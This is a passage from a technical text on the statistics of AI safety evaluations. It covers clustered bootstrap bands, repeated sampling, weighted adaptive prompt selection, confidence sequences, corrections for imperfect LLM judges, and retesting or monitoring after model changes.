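An evaluator who calibrates a band by bootstrap has to keep each cluster together. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a Python function that does this for a single average. The same idea extends to the bootstrap band described earlier for fitted failure rates, with two changes. First, the evaluator draws 100 templates with replacement from each kind's 100 templates, rather than drawing single prompts, and includes all ten of a template's prompts and their outcomes each time it is drawn. Second, the evaluator divides each kind's error by its clustered standard error before taking the largest over the six kinds.

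The evaluator resamples whole templates, because drawing prompts one at a time would lose the correlation between prompts that share a template. For a fitted failure rate curve, the evaluator refits the curve to each resample.

Some templates may supply prompts for several kinds, for example if the evaluator fills the same sentence with medical, legal and financial topics. The evaluator should then use the same draw of templates for all kinds, so that errors shared between kinds stay shared. If prompts also have repeated outputs, resampling the templates is enough, because each drawn template includes all its prompts and their outputs.

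This bootstrap needs many clusters and enough failures spread among them. If all 20 failures of kind A come from two templates, about 13% of resamples contain neither template and show no failures. In that case, the template count described above is safer.

### Several outputs from one prompt

Outputs from the same prompt also form a cluster, and they are often more correlated than outputs from different prompts that share a template. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two sets of instructions. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

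With a ρ of 0.74, five outputs from each of 200 prompts give about as much information as one output from each of 250 independent prompts. An evaluator who tested kinds A to F this way would have a margin of 10.4 points instead of 5.2, with the same 1,000 outputs per kind.

This correlation explains Ye's observation that the usual pooled interval in the same study was only about half as wide as it should be for new problems. The variance factor implies that the correct interval is 1.99 times as wide as the pooled one, and Zhou and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.05. The small excess is probably because their bootstrap resamples problems and then resamples the runs within each problem, which counts some of the variation between runs twice.

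A model's temperature, which controls how randomly it samples its outputs, affects ρ. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3, and higher settings would probably make repeats more informative. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test. It may not reduce the noise either. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% over a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single sampled answer already had a total variance of 1/4 before the change, so lowering the temperature does not reduce the total variance, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

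In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran safety prompts 100 times each and found failure rates of about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A few prompts that fail every time could also produce the 5.5% average, so the counts for individual prompts are needed to support Broadwater's conclusion that the failures at temperature 0 show unpredictable behaviour.

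### More prompts or more repeats?

If the evaluator wants to estimate the average failure rate on new prompts of a given kind, and running a new prompt takes no more resources than repeating an old one, one output per prompt is best. Repeats reduce only the part of the variance that comes from randomly sampling outputs. In the programming study, unlimited repeats on the same problems would have narrowed the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

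Repeats can still make sense if writing and checking a prompt is expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per problem,

R = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a problem / cost of an output ),

here rewritten in terms of ρ. With their pooled estimates, R reaches 1 when a problem costs about 3.5 outputs and 5 when it costs about 88. They describe 3.5 as the point where repetition starts to pay, but runs come in whole numbers. By the same calculation, a second run is worthwhile only if a problem costs more than about seven outputs. A pilot with two or three runs per problem is enough to estimate ρ roughly.

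Repeated runs on a fixed benchmark also help show how much the score varies by chance. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and seek the average over all 4,400 runs. With one run per task, an evaluator cannot distinguish a model that always passes 40% of the tasks and always fails the rest from one that passes two of the five runs on every task. The observed score is exact in the first case but varies by chance in the second, so the interval has to be wide enough for both.

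Cheng and colleagues therefore use 1,100 outputs to run each of the 880 tasks once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the two runs rarely disagree, the unobserved runs probably match too, and the interval can be narrower. On a real coding benchmark, the average interval was narrower than with simple random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The gain applies only to the score on those 880 tasks, not to scores on new tasks.

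Finding the individual prompts on which a model fails takes far more outputs per prompt than estimating its average failure rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* compares 5 and 150 outputs for each of 5,694 safety prompts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average failure rate hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. To show with 95% confidence that every one of the 5,694 prompts has a failure rate below 10%, an evaluator would need at least 111 outputs from each, all without failures.

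### Searching for failures

An evaluator with a limited budget may want to concentrate on prompts that seem likely to fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* trains a model on the first five outputs per prompt and uses it to rank the prompts that had not failed in those outputs. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the prompts that later failed, two and a half times as many as a random tenth. Choosing prompts similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well.

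This is useful for finding failures but overestimates how common they are. In the top tenth, 41% of prompts failed at least once in the deeper test, compared with 16% of all the prompts that had passed the first five runs.

The same can happen within kind D. Suppose the model fails on 24% of the prompts in D's hard half and 4% in its easy half, an average of 14%. An evaluator who notices this early and takes 80% of the prompts from the hard half will observe a failure rate of about 20%. With 1,000 prompts, the exact interval starts at about 17%, so D wrongly enters the inner region at a 15% threshold. More prompts chosen in the same way would only narrow the interval around 20%.

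If the evaluator knows how likely each prompt was to be chosen, weighting the prompts can correct this. Hard prompts were 80% of the sample but are 50% of the kind, so each hard prompt gets a weight of 50/80, or 0.625. Each easy prompt gets a weight of 50/20, or 2.5. The weighted failure rate is 14% on average.

The general version can also use predictions from another model or from past tests. For a pool of N prompts, let pᵢ be the predicted failure probability of prompt i, qᵢ the probability of choosing it next, and Yᵢ its outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). Each test gives the estimate

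average of p over all N prompts + (Yᵢ − pᵢ) / (N · qᵢ).

Dividing by qᵢ cancels the extra chance of choosing a likely failure, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions make it less noisy. The evaluator must set every qᵢ above zero before seeing the outcome. Very small values are also a problem, because if a prompt has a hundredth of its fair chance of selection and then gives a surprising result, the formula multiplies the surprise by 100.

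*CELEUS* (2026) uses weights of this kind and guarantees every remaining prompt at least 40% of the chance it would have if all were equally likely to be drawn. Its estimates for three benchmarks were off by 1 to 2 percentage points when the weights were left out. The weighted method needed 54% to 62% fewer labelled prompts than a standard sequential method to reach a given precision. Most of that reduction came from drawing prompts without replacement and using a more efficient interval. Predictions and guided selection together reduced the number of labelled prompts needed by 18% to 37% compared with a version that had neither.

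*CELEUS* also shows that intervals can miss the true value too often when an evaluator adapts without such a correction. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, groups the prompts using results it has already seen and then computes intervals from the same results. In a simulation designed to expose this weakness, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16% of the time instead of 5%.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) compares several rules for choosing the next question based on how earlier models did on the same benchmark. On some datasets, choosing uniformly at random beat the more elaborate rules. Hsu and Shekhar attribute slow progress mainly to poor predictions and very uneven selection probabilities.

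An evaluator cannot weight prompts that a human tester or an AI attacker rewrites until one works, because nobody knows the probability of arriving at a particular wording. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but the evaluator cannot use it to estimate a failure rate. If the search finds a family of failures, the evaluator can add that family as a new cell, as described earlier.

### Stopping when the result looks good

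Even with randomly drawn prompts, a band can lose its coverage if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose the true failure rate for one kind of prompt is 10%. An evaluator calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as the interval excludes 10%. Each interval has about a 5% chance of error, but the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is about 19%. For a band over six kinds, the chance of an error in at least one of ten checks is roughly 20%. If the evaluator can keep adding prompts without limit, an ordinary interval is certain to exclude the true rate eventually.

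If the evaluator can list the checks in advance, correcting for them widens the margin only slightly. Dividing the 5% among six kinds and ten checks increases the simple band's margin at 1,000 prompts from 5.2 to 6.2 points.

A confidence sequence allows a check after every prompt. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size n, that are all correct together:

P( Lₙ(x) ≤ μ(x) ≤ Uₙ(x) for every kind x and every n ) ≥ 0.95

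*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, gives a simple way to build a confidence sequence. It assigns a share 6/(π²n²) of the allowed error to each sample size n. These shares add up to 1 over all n, so the union bound covers every possible stopping point. For six kinds, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 9.9 points at 1,000 prompts. Allowing any stopping point makes this margin much wider, though better sequences exist.

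*CELEUS* uses sequences based on betting, as do Hsu and Shekhar. To test whether a kind's failure rate could be 10%, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is lower. One possible bet multiplies the stake by 1.089 after each pass and by 0.2 after each failure. If the true rate is 10%, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 240 in a fair game is at most 1/240, or 0.42%. This is the error that the exact band allows at each end of each interval, so the evaluator can rule out 10% once the stake reaches 240. The evaluator can also rule out all higher rates, because they make the same bet less favorable.

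With this bet, 65 passes in a row would clear a kind at 10%. A kind that fails 2% of the time, as A might, would typically need about 110 prompts instead of the planned 1,000. The evaluator must choose each bet before seeing the next outcome. A badly chosen bet wastes prompts but does not affect coverage. Prompts that share a template are not independent, but the templates are, so the evaluator can bet on each template's average outcome.

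Betting against every possible failure rate, in both directions, gives a confidence sequence for the whole band. The inversion theorem then applies at every sample size n, so with 95% confidence the regions are right at every threshold and every n. The evaluator can therefore choose both when to stop and which threshold to use after seeing the data.

The evaluator can also stop testing different kinds of prompt at different times, and can decide after each result which kind to test next. The intervals for each kind are valid however many prompts the evaluator tests, so if A needs fewer prompts, the evaluator can test more of a borderline kind such as C. Within each kind, the evaluator must still draw prompts in random order. An evaluator who picks out prompts the model is likely to fail on must also use the weights.

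The observed failure rate remains biased even when the confidence interval is valid. If the evaluator stops testing a kind of prompt as soon as it looks safe, the observed failure rate for that kind will tend to be too low. The evaluator should therefore base conclusions on the interval rather than the observed rate.

### Bayesian stopping rules

Some Bayesian methods need no correction for stopping. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that a posterior distribution depends only on the data and the prior, not on why the evaluator stopped. This does not guarantee coverage, however. With a flat prior and many prompts, a 95% posterior interval is almost the same as an ordinary 95% interval, so it will eventually exclude the true rate if the evaluator keeps checking. *Knowing When to Stop* also warns that its stopping decisions may be unreliable if the evaluator chooses items adaptively or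 the model changes during the test.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a success probability above a given threshold. After each output, they use a posterior to calculate which prompt's next result would most reduce the uncertainty about this number, and they repeat that prompt. Prompts with success probabilities far from the threshold soon need no more repeats.

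On two benchmarks for AI agents, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer outputs than repeating every prompt equally often, and on a comparison of two chatbots it needed less than half as many. It offered little advantage on a set of harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them in the same way. The method assumes a separate prior for each prompt and treats the prompts as unrelated. It also chooses which prompts to repeat with one threshold in mind, so the results may be imprecise at another.

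### Level set estimation

When inputs lie on a scale, such as prompt length, a test at one length also gives information about nearby lengths. Level set estimation uses this information to choose where to test next. After each measurement, it classifies every candidate input as above the threshold, below it or undecided. It usually does this by comparing both ends of an interval with the threshold, as in the inversion of a band.

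An input whose value is almost exactly at the threshold could use up all the measurements. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a margin ε. Its method gives each candidate input the most probable of three labels: above the threshold, below it, or within ε/2 of it. For a threshold of 10% and a margin of 4 percentage points, the third label means a failure rate between 8% and 12%. The method next measures the candidate whose label is most likely to be wrong. It stops when the labels' error probabilities add up to at most, say, 5%, because the chance that any label is wrong is then at most 5%.

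These probabilities come from a Gaussian process, a model that treats the unknown function as random and assumes that nearby inputs have similar values. The method also requires a finite list of candidates, normally distributed measurement errors, and a threshold and margin fixed in advance. Ishibashi and colleagues tested it on artificial functions and on the quality of silicon ingots, where a smooth function is a reasonable assumption. For an AI model's failures, the 5% would be reliable only if the failure rate varied as smoothly as the Gaussian process assumes. A Gaussian process fitted to a few fractions of blue balls could assign a high probability to the spike at 2/7 being safe, and the method would then never test it. Pass-or-fail outcomes also need a different error model.

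For separate kinds of request, an evaluator can use the margin without the Gaussian process. The evaluator runs a confidence sequence for each kind and stops testing that kind once its interval lies wholly above 10%, wholly below 10%, or between 8% and 12%. If the intervals keep shrinking, every kind eventually meets one of these conditions, even one with a true failure rate of exactly 10%. The 10% threshold affects only when testing stops, so readers can still apply any other threshold to the final band.

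## Imperfect judges and changes to the deployed model

The band describes how often a judge labels the outputs of one version of the model as failures. The judge may be wrong, and the developer may change the model after the test.

### Converting the threshold

A judge can miss failures and raise false alarms. Its sensitivity s is the share of true failures that it labels as failures. Its false positive rate f is the share of acceptable outputs that it labels as failures. If the true failure rate is μ, correctly labelled failures make up sμ of all outputs and false alarms make up f(1 − μ), so

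judged rate = sμ + f(1 − μ) = f + (s − f)μ.

If s is 0.90 and f is 0.04, a kind with a true failure rate of 10% has a judged rate of 0.04 + 0.86 × 0.10, or 12.6%. As long as s is larger than f, the judged rate rises with the true rate, so the true rate is at least 10% exactly when the judged rate is at least 12.6%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversion to certify a model against one threshold. An evaluator with a band can compare the same six intervals with the converted thresholds.

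| Kind | Exact band for the judged rate | True c = 5% (judged 8.3%) | True c = 10% (judged 12.6%) | True c = 20% (judged 21.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% to 3.5% | below | below | below |
| B | 3.4% to 7.1% | below | below | below |
| C | 6.8% to 11.6% | undecided | below | below |
| D | 11.2% to 17.1% | inner | undecided | below |
| E | 18.6% to 25.6% | inner | inner | undecided |
| F | 31.1% to 39.1% | inner | inner | inner |

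At 10%, D is no longer in the inner region, and C is now below the threshold. With these error rates, the judge's labels overstate true failure rates below about 29% and understate higher ones. D's judged rate of 14% corresponds to a true rate of 11.6%, and F's 35% corresponds to 36.0%.

If the judge raised false alarms at the assumed rate of 4%, even a model that never failed would have a judged rate of 4%, but the interval for kind A ends at 3.5%. So either the band is wrong or the judge's false-alarm rate on A is below 4%. The verdict on A still holds if the judge catches more than about 35% of A's failures, because a true failure rate of 10% would then give a judged rate above 3.5%.

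The evaluator can make this correction after seeing the results because the band covers every judged threshold at once, including 12.6%. If someone later shows that the false positive rate is 6%, the judged threshold becomes 14.4% and the evaluator can reuse the band. The evaluator can't reuse it with a different judge, because each judge has its own judged rate function and switching judges amounts to changing the definition of a failure. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data.

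### Errors that depend on the input

If the judge's error rates vary between inputs, so does the judged threshold:

c′(x) = f(x) + (s(x) − f(x)) · c

Telschow and colleagues proved that a band supports such thresholds too. For a kind of request, s and f are the averages within that kind, so the judge doesn't have to be equally reliable on every prompt in it.

The conclusion about D depends heavily on these rates. If the judge's false positive rate on D is 1%, the judged threshold is 9.9% and D belongs in the inner region. If that rate is 10%, the judged threshold is 18% and D is below the 10% limit.

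Judges do seem to vary in this way. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused a request about violence, but much less on cultural sensitivity. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used one pair of error rates to correct the scores on several subsets of a benchmark. The subsets were easier than the whole benchmark, so the correction was too large, and the paper treats the corrected scores only as a diagnostic.

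### How much judges vary with their instructions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in models' explanations of moral judgments and tried three sets of judge instructions. When the instructions asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the judge caught 31% of omissions (explanations with a necessary step removed). It caught 79% when given definitions of the error types, and 90% when specifically asked to look for missing premises. It also wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations under the first two sets of instructions and 50% under the third. If every failure were an omission, a threshold of 10% on the true failure rate would correspond to thresholds of 21.1%, 25.9% and 54.0% on the judged failure rate.

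Smaller changes in wording can matter too. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses to 400 harmful requests using 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judged rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Among versions with the same structure and persona, the rate still differed by up to 20.1 percentage points.

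The effect also differed between categories. Averaged over the models, the judged rate moved by 39.6 points for copyright requests and 4.3 for chemical and biological ones. It did not move for harassment, where the judge found almost no harmful responses under any wording. At a 10% threshold, the verdict on copyright could therefore depend on the judge's instructions alone. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't establish which wording gave the most accurate judgments.

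A judge's individual labels can change while its average score stays about the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tried several changes to the instructions of a judge that compares pairs of answers. Telling the judge to put more weight on accuracy barely moved the overall score, but the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than when the judge was simply rerun. Such changes might cancel out over a whole benchmark but not within each kind of request.

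A majority vote of several judges helps less than one might hope, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), predictions of the vote's accuracy on one benchmark were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed independent errors, and by 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation between errors.

### Estimating the error rates from human labels

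Evaluators usually have to estimate s and f from outputs that people have also labelled. They can allot part of the same 5% error probability to the uncertainty in these estimates.

Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from the six kinds. They find 122 failures, of which the judge caught 110, and 878 acceptable outputs, of which the judge flagged 35. The evaluator assumes that s, the share of failures the judge catches, and f, the share of acceptable outputs it flags, are the same for every kind. The evaluator allows a 3% chance of error for the judged band and 1% each for s and f. The exact intervals are 81.2% to 95.8% for s and 2.5% to 6.0% for f. Since the judged threshold rises with both, a true threshold of 10% corresponds to a judged threshold between 10.4% and 15.0%. A kind enters the inner region only if the lower end of its judged band is at least 15.0%, and the evaluator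 clears it only if the upper end is under 10.4%.

A and B are then below the threshold, E and F are in the inner region, and C and D are undecided. By the union bound, the regions are right at every true threshold at once with 95% confidence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) also translates limits on a judge's error rates directly into limits on the true rate.

For a threshold fixed in advance, Feng and colleagues combine the uncertainties more efficiently. They add the variances from n judged outputs, n₁ human-labelled failures and n₀ human-labelled acceptable outputs:

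c′(1 − c′)/n + c² · s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − c)² · f(1 − f)/n₀

In the example, the margin for each kind is about 18% wider than it would be if the evaluator knew s and f. Most of the increase comes from the last term, so at low thresholds it's more useful to measure the false positive rate precisely than the sensitivity. Feng and colleagues' theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow, although they describe their guarantee as valid in finite samples. They suggest exact intervals for rare failures and very small human-labelled sets.

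### Is the judge worth using?

Ignoring the judge's errors can make confidence intervals unreliable. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. With 1,000 judged answers, uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. Intervals corrected with 200 human labels contained it about 95% of the time.

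But the evaluator could use the human labels directly. In the example, 1,000 human labels spread evenly over the six kinds would probably give the same verdicts at the 10% threshold. The judge becomes useful when it labels far more outputs than people can. With 10,000 judged outputs per kind, the upper end of C's interval would be about 9.8%, so the evaluator could clear C.

Even with unlimited judged outputs, many judges are not accurate enough to reduce the number of human labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels than direct checking at the same precision, not counting the work of finding enough right and wrong answers for calibration. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5,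 but correcting for its errors would have needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 mostly answers correctly, so a judge can reach high accuracy by accepting nearly every answer.

If the error rates differ between kinds, the evaluator can have people recheck a random sample of each kind and use

true rate = judged rate + share of missed failures − share of false alarms.

Both shares are fractions of all outputs of that kind. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few reliable labels with many unreliable ones. It does not assume that the judge is equally reliable everywhere, and an evaluator can build the band from exact intervals for the three quantities. If the judge misclassifies 10% of failures and 4% of acceptable outputs on kind D, this method needs about 45% as many human labels as direct checking, given unlimited judged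 outputs.

The formula requires the human-labelled sample to have the same failure rate as the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues' correction with s and f allows the failure rates to differ, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage in simulations where the calibration data had a different success rate from the test data. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method, which uses continuous judge scores, was off by up to 14 points.

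All these methods treat human labels as the truth. If people also overlook subtle failures, the corrected band describes the rate at which people would label outputs as failures.

### When users send different prompts

A change in what users ask doesn't change μ(x) for any fixed input x, so a band over individual inputs remains valid. But the average over a kind of request can change, even if each kind stays as common as before. In the earlier example of kind D, if hard prompts rose from half of the kind to 80%, its failure rate would rise from 14% to 20%, which is above the upper end of the exact interval.

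The evaluator can allow for moderate shifts in advance. Suppose that, within each kind, every type of prompt remains between half and twice as common as before. The new average failure rate is then between half and twice the old one, because each prompt's contribution to the average changes by at most a factor of two. If the labels are correct, A's new rate is at most 7.0% and F's is at least 15.5%, so the verdicts on A and F at the 10% threshold still hold, but the other four kinds become undecided.

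This argument does not cover prompts that were absent from the test population. If a judge supplied the labels, a new mix of prompts can also change the judge's average error rates within a kind of prompt, and the evaluator would need new human labels to convert the thresholds.

### When the model changes

A new model version, system prompt or tool can change μ(x), and the old regions then carry no guarantee. Most failure rates may barely change, but the old data can't be used to tell which ones. Park and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.2 and found judged error rates of 19%, 23% and 26%. With only 50 scenarios per version, these differences could be due to chance, but a real change can't be ruled out either.

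Users may not know that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for shifts in the probabilities that hosted models assigned to their outputs and found 37 suspected changes across 29 model endpoints from seven providers. Two of the providers declined to discuss the changes, but one of them said it makes changes regularly.

The judge's old error rates may not apply to the new version either. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49), because the judge missed a much larger share of Gemma's wrong answers than of Qwen's. Two versions of one model may be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but the evaluator should check the judge's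 error rates using human labels for the new version.

### What retesting can restore

A full retest gives the new version its own band and 95% guarantee. The evaluator can reuse the old prompts if the developer did not use them to change the model. If the developer trained the model to pass those prompts, the results will probably overstate its reliability on others. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh set from a shifted distribution. For the band to be valid, the fresh set must also be a random sample from the population the evaluator wants to describe.

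Comparing the outputs of two model versions can sometimes replace new labels. *RADE* measures the share of requests on which the versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or refusing, but this misses changes in the content of an answer. If the versions produce word-for-word the same output on at least 98% of a kind's prompts, the failure rate for that kind can have changed by at most two percentage points, so the evaluator can widen the old interval by that much. The 98% must itself be a confidence bound, with its own share of the 5%. This works for small changes to a model that gives the same output every time, but rarely for one that samples its outputs at random.

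### Monitoring between tests

Evaluators can use monitoring to decide when to retest a model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts to a deployed model and uses sequential tests, which can be checked at any time, to accumulate evidence that its behaviour has changed. An alarm does not show that any failure rate has crossed a threshold. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model has not changed, because a change could affect only a narrow kind of request that the fixed prompts do not include.

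The evaluator can monitor failure rates directly by labeling a random sample of current outputs of each kind. A confidence sequence that keeps adding to the old data would be misleading here, because it assumes a constant rate. If a kind fails on 5% of 10,000 outputs and then on 20% of the next 1,000, its running average is only 6.4%.

A simple alternative is to build a new band every week from that week's outputs. With 1,000 independently sampled outputs of each of the six kinds per week, splitting the 5% chance of error equally across 52 weeks widens the simple band's margin from 5.2 to 6.9 percentage points. We can then be 95% confident that the regions for all 52 weeks are correct for each week's average failure rates, at every threshold. If the model changes midweek, that week's band describes a mixture of the two versions.

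A judge can label most of these outputs if people keep rechecking some of them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities, because a judge's error rates can depend on what an AI agent did and so may not carry over to another agent. The formula that accounts for missed failures and false alarms can be used to include these audits in the weekly band. If people check only the outputs the judge flags, they can measure its false alarms but not the failures it misses.
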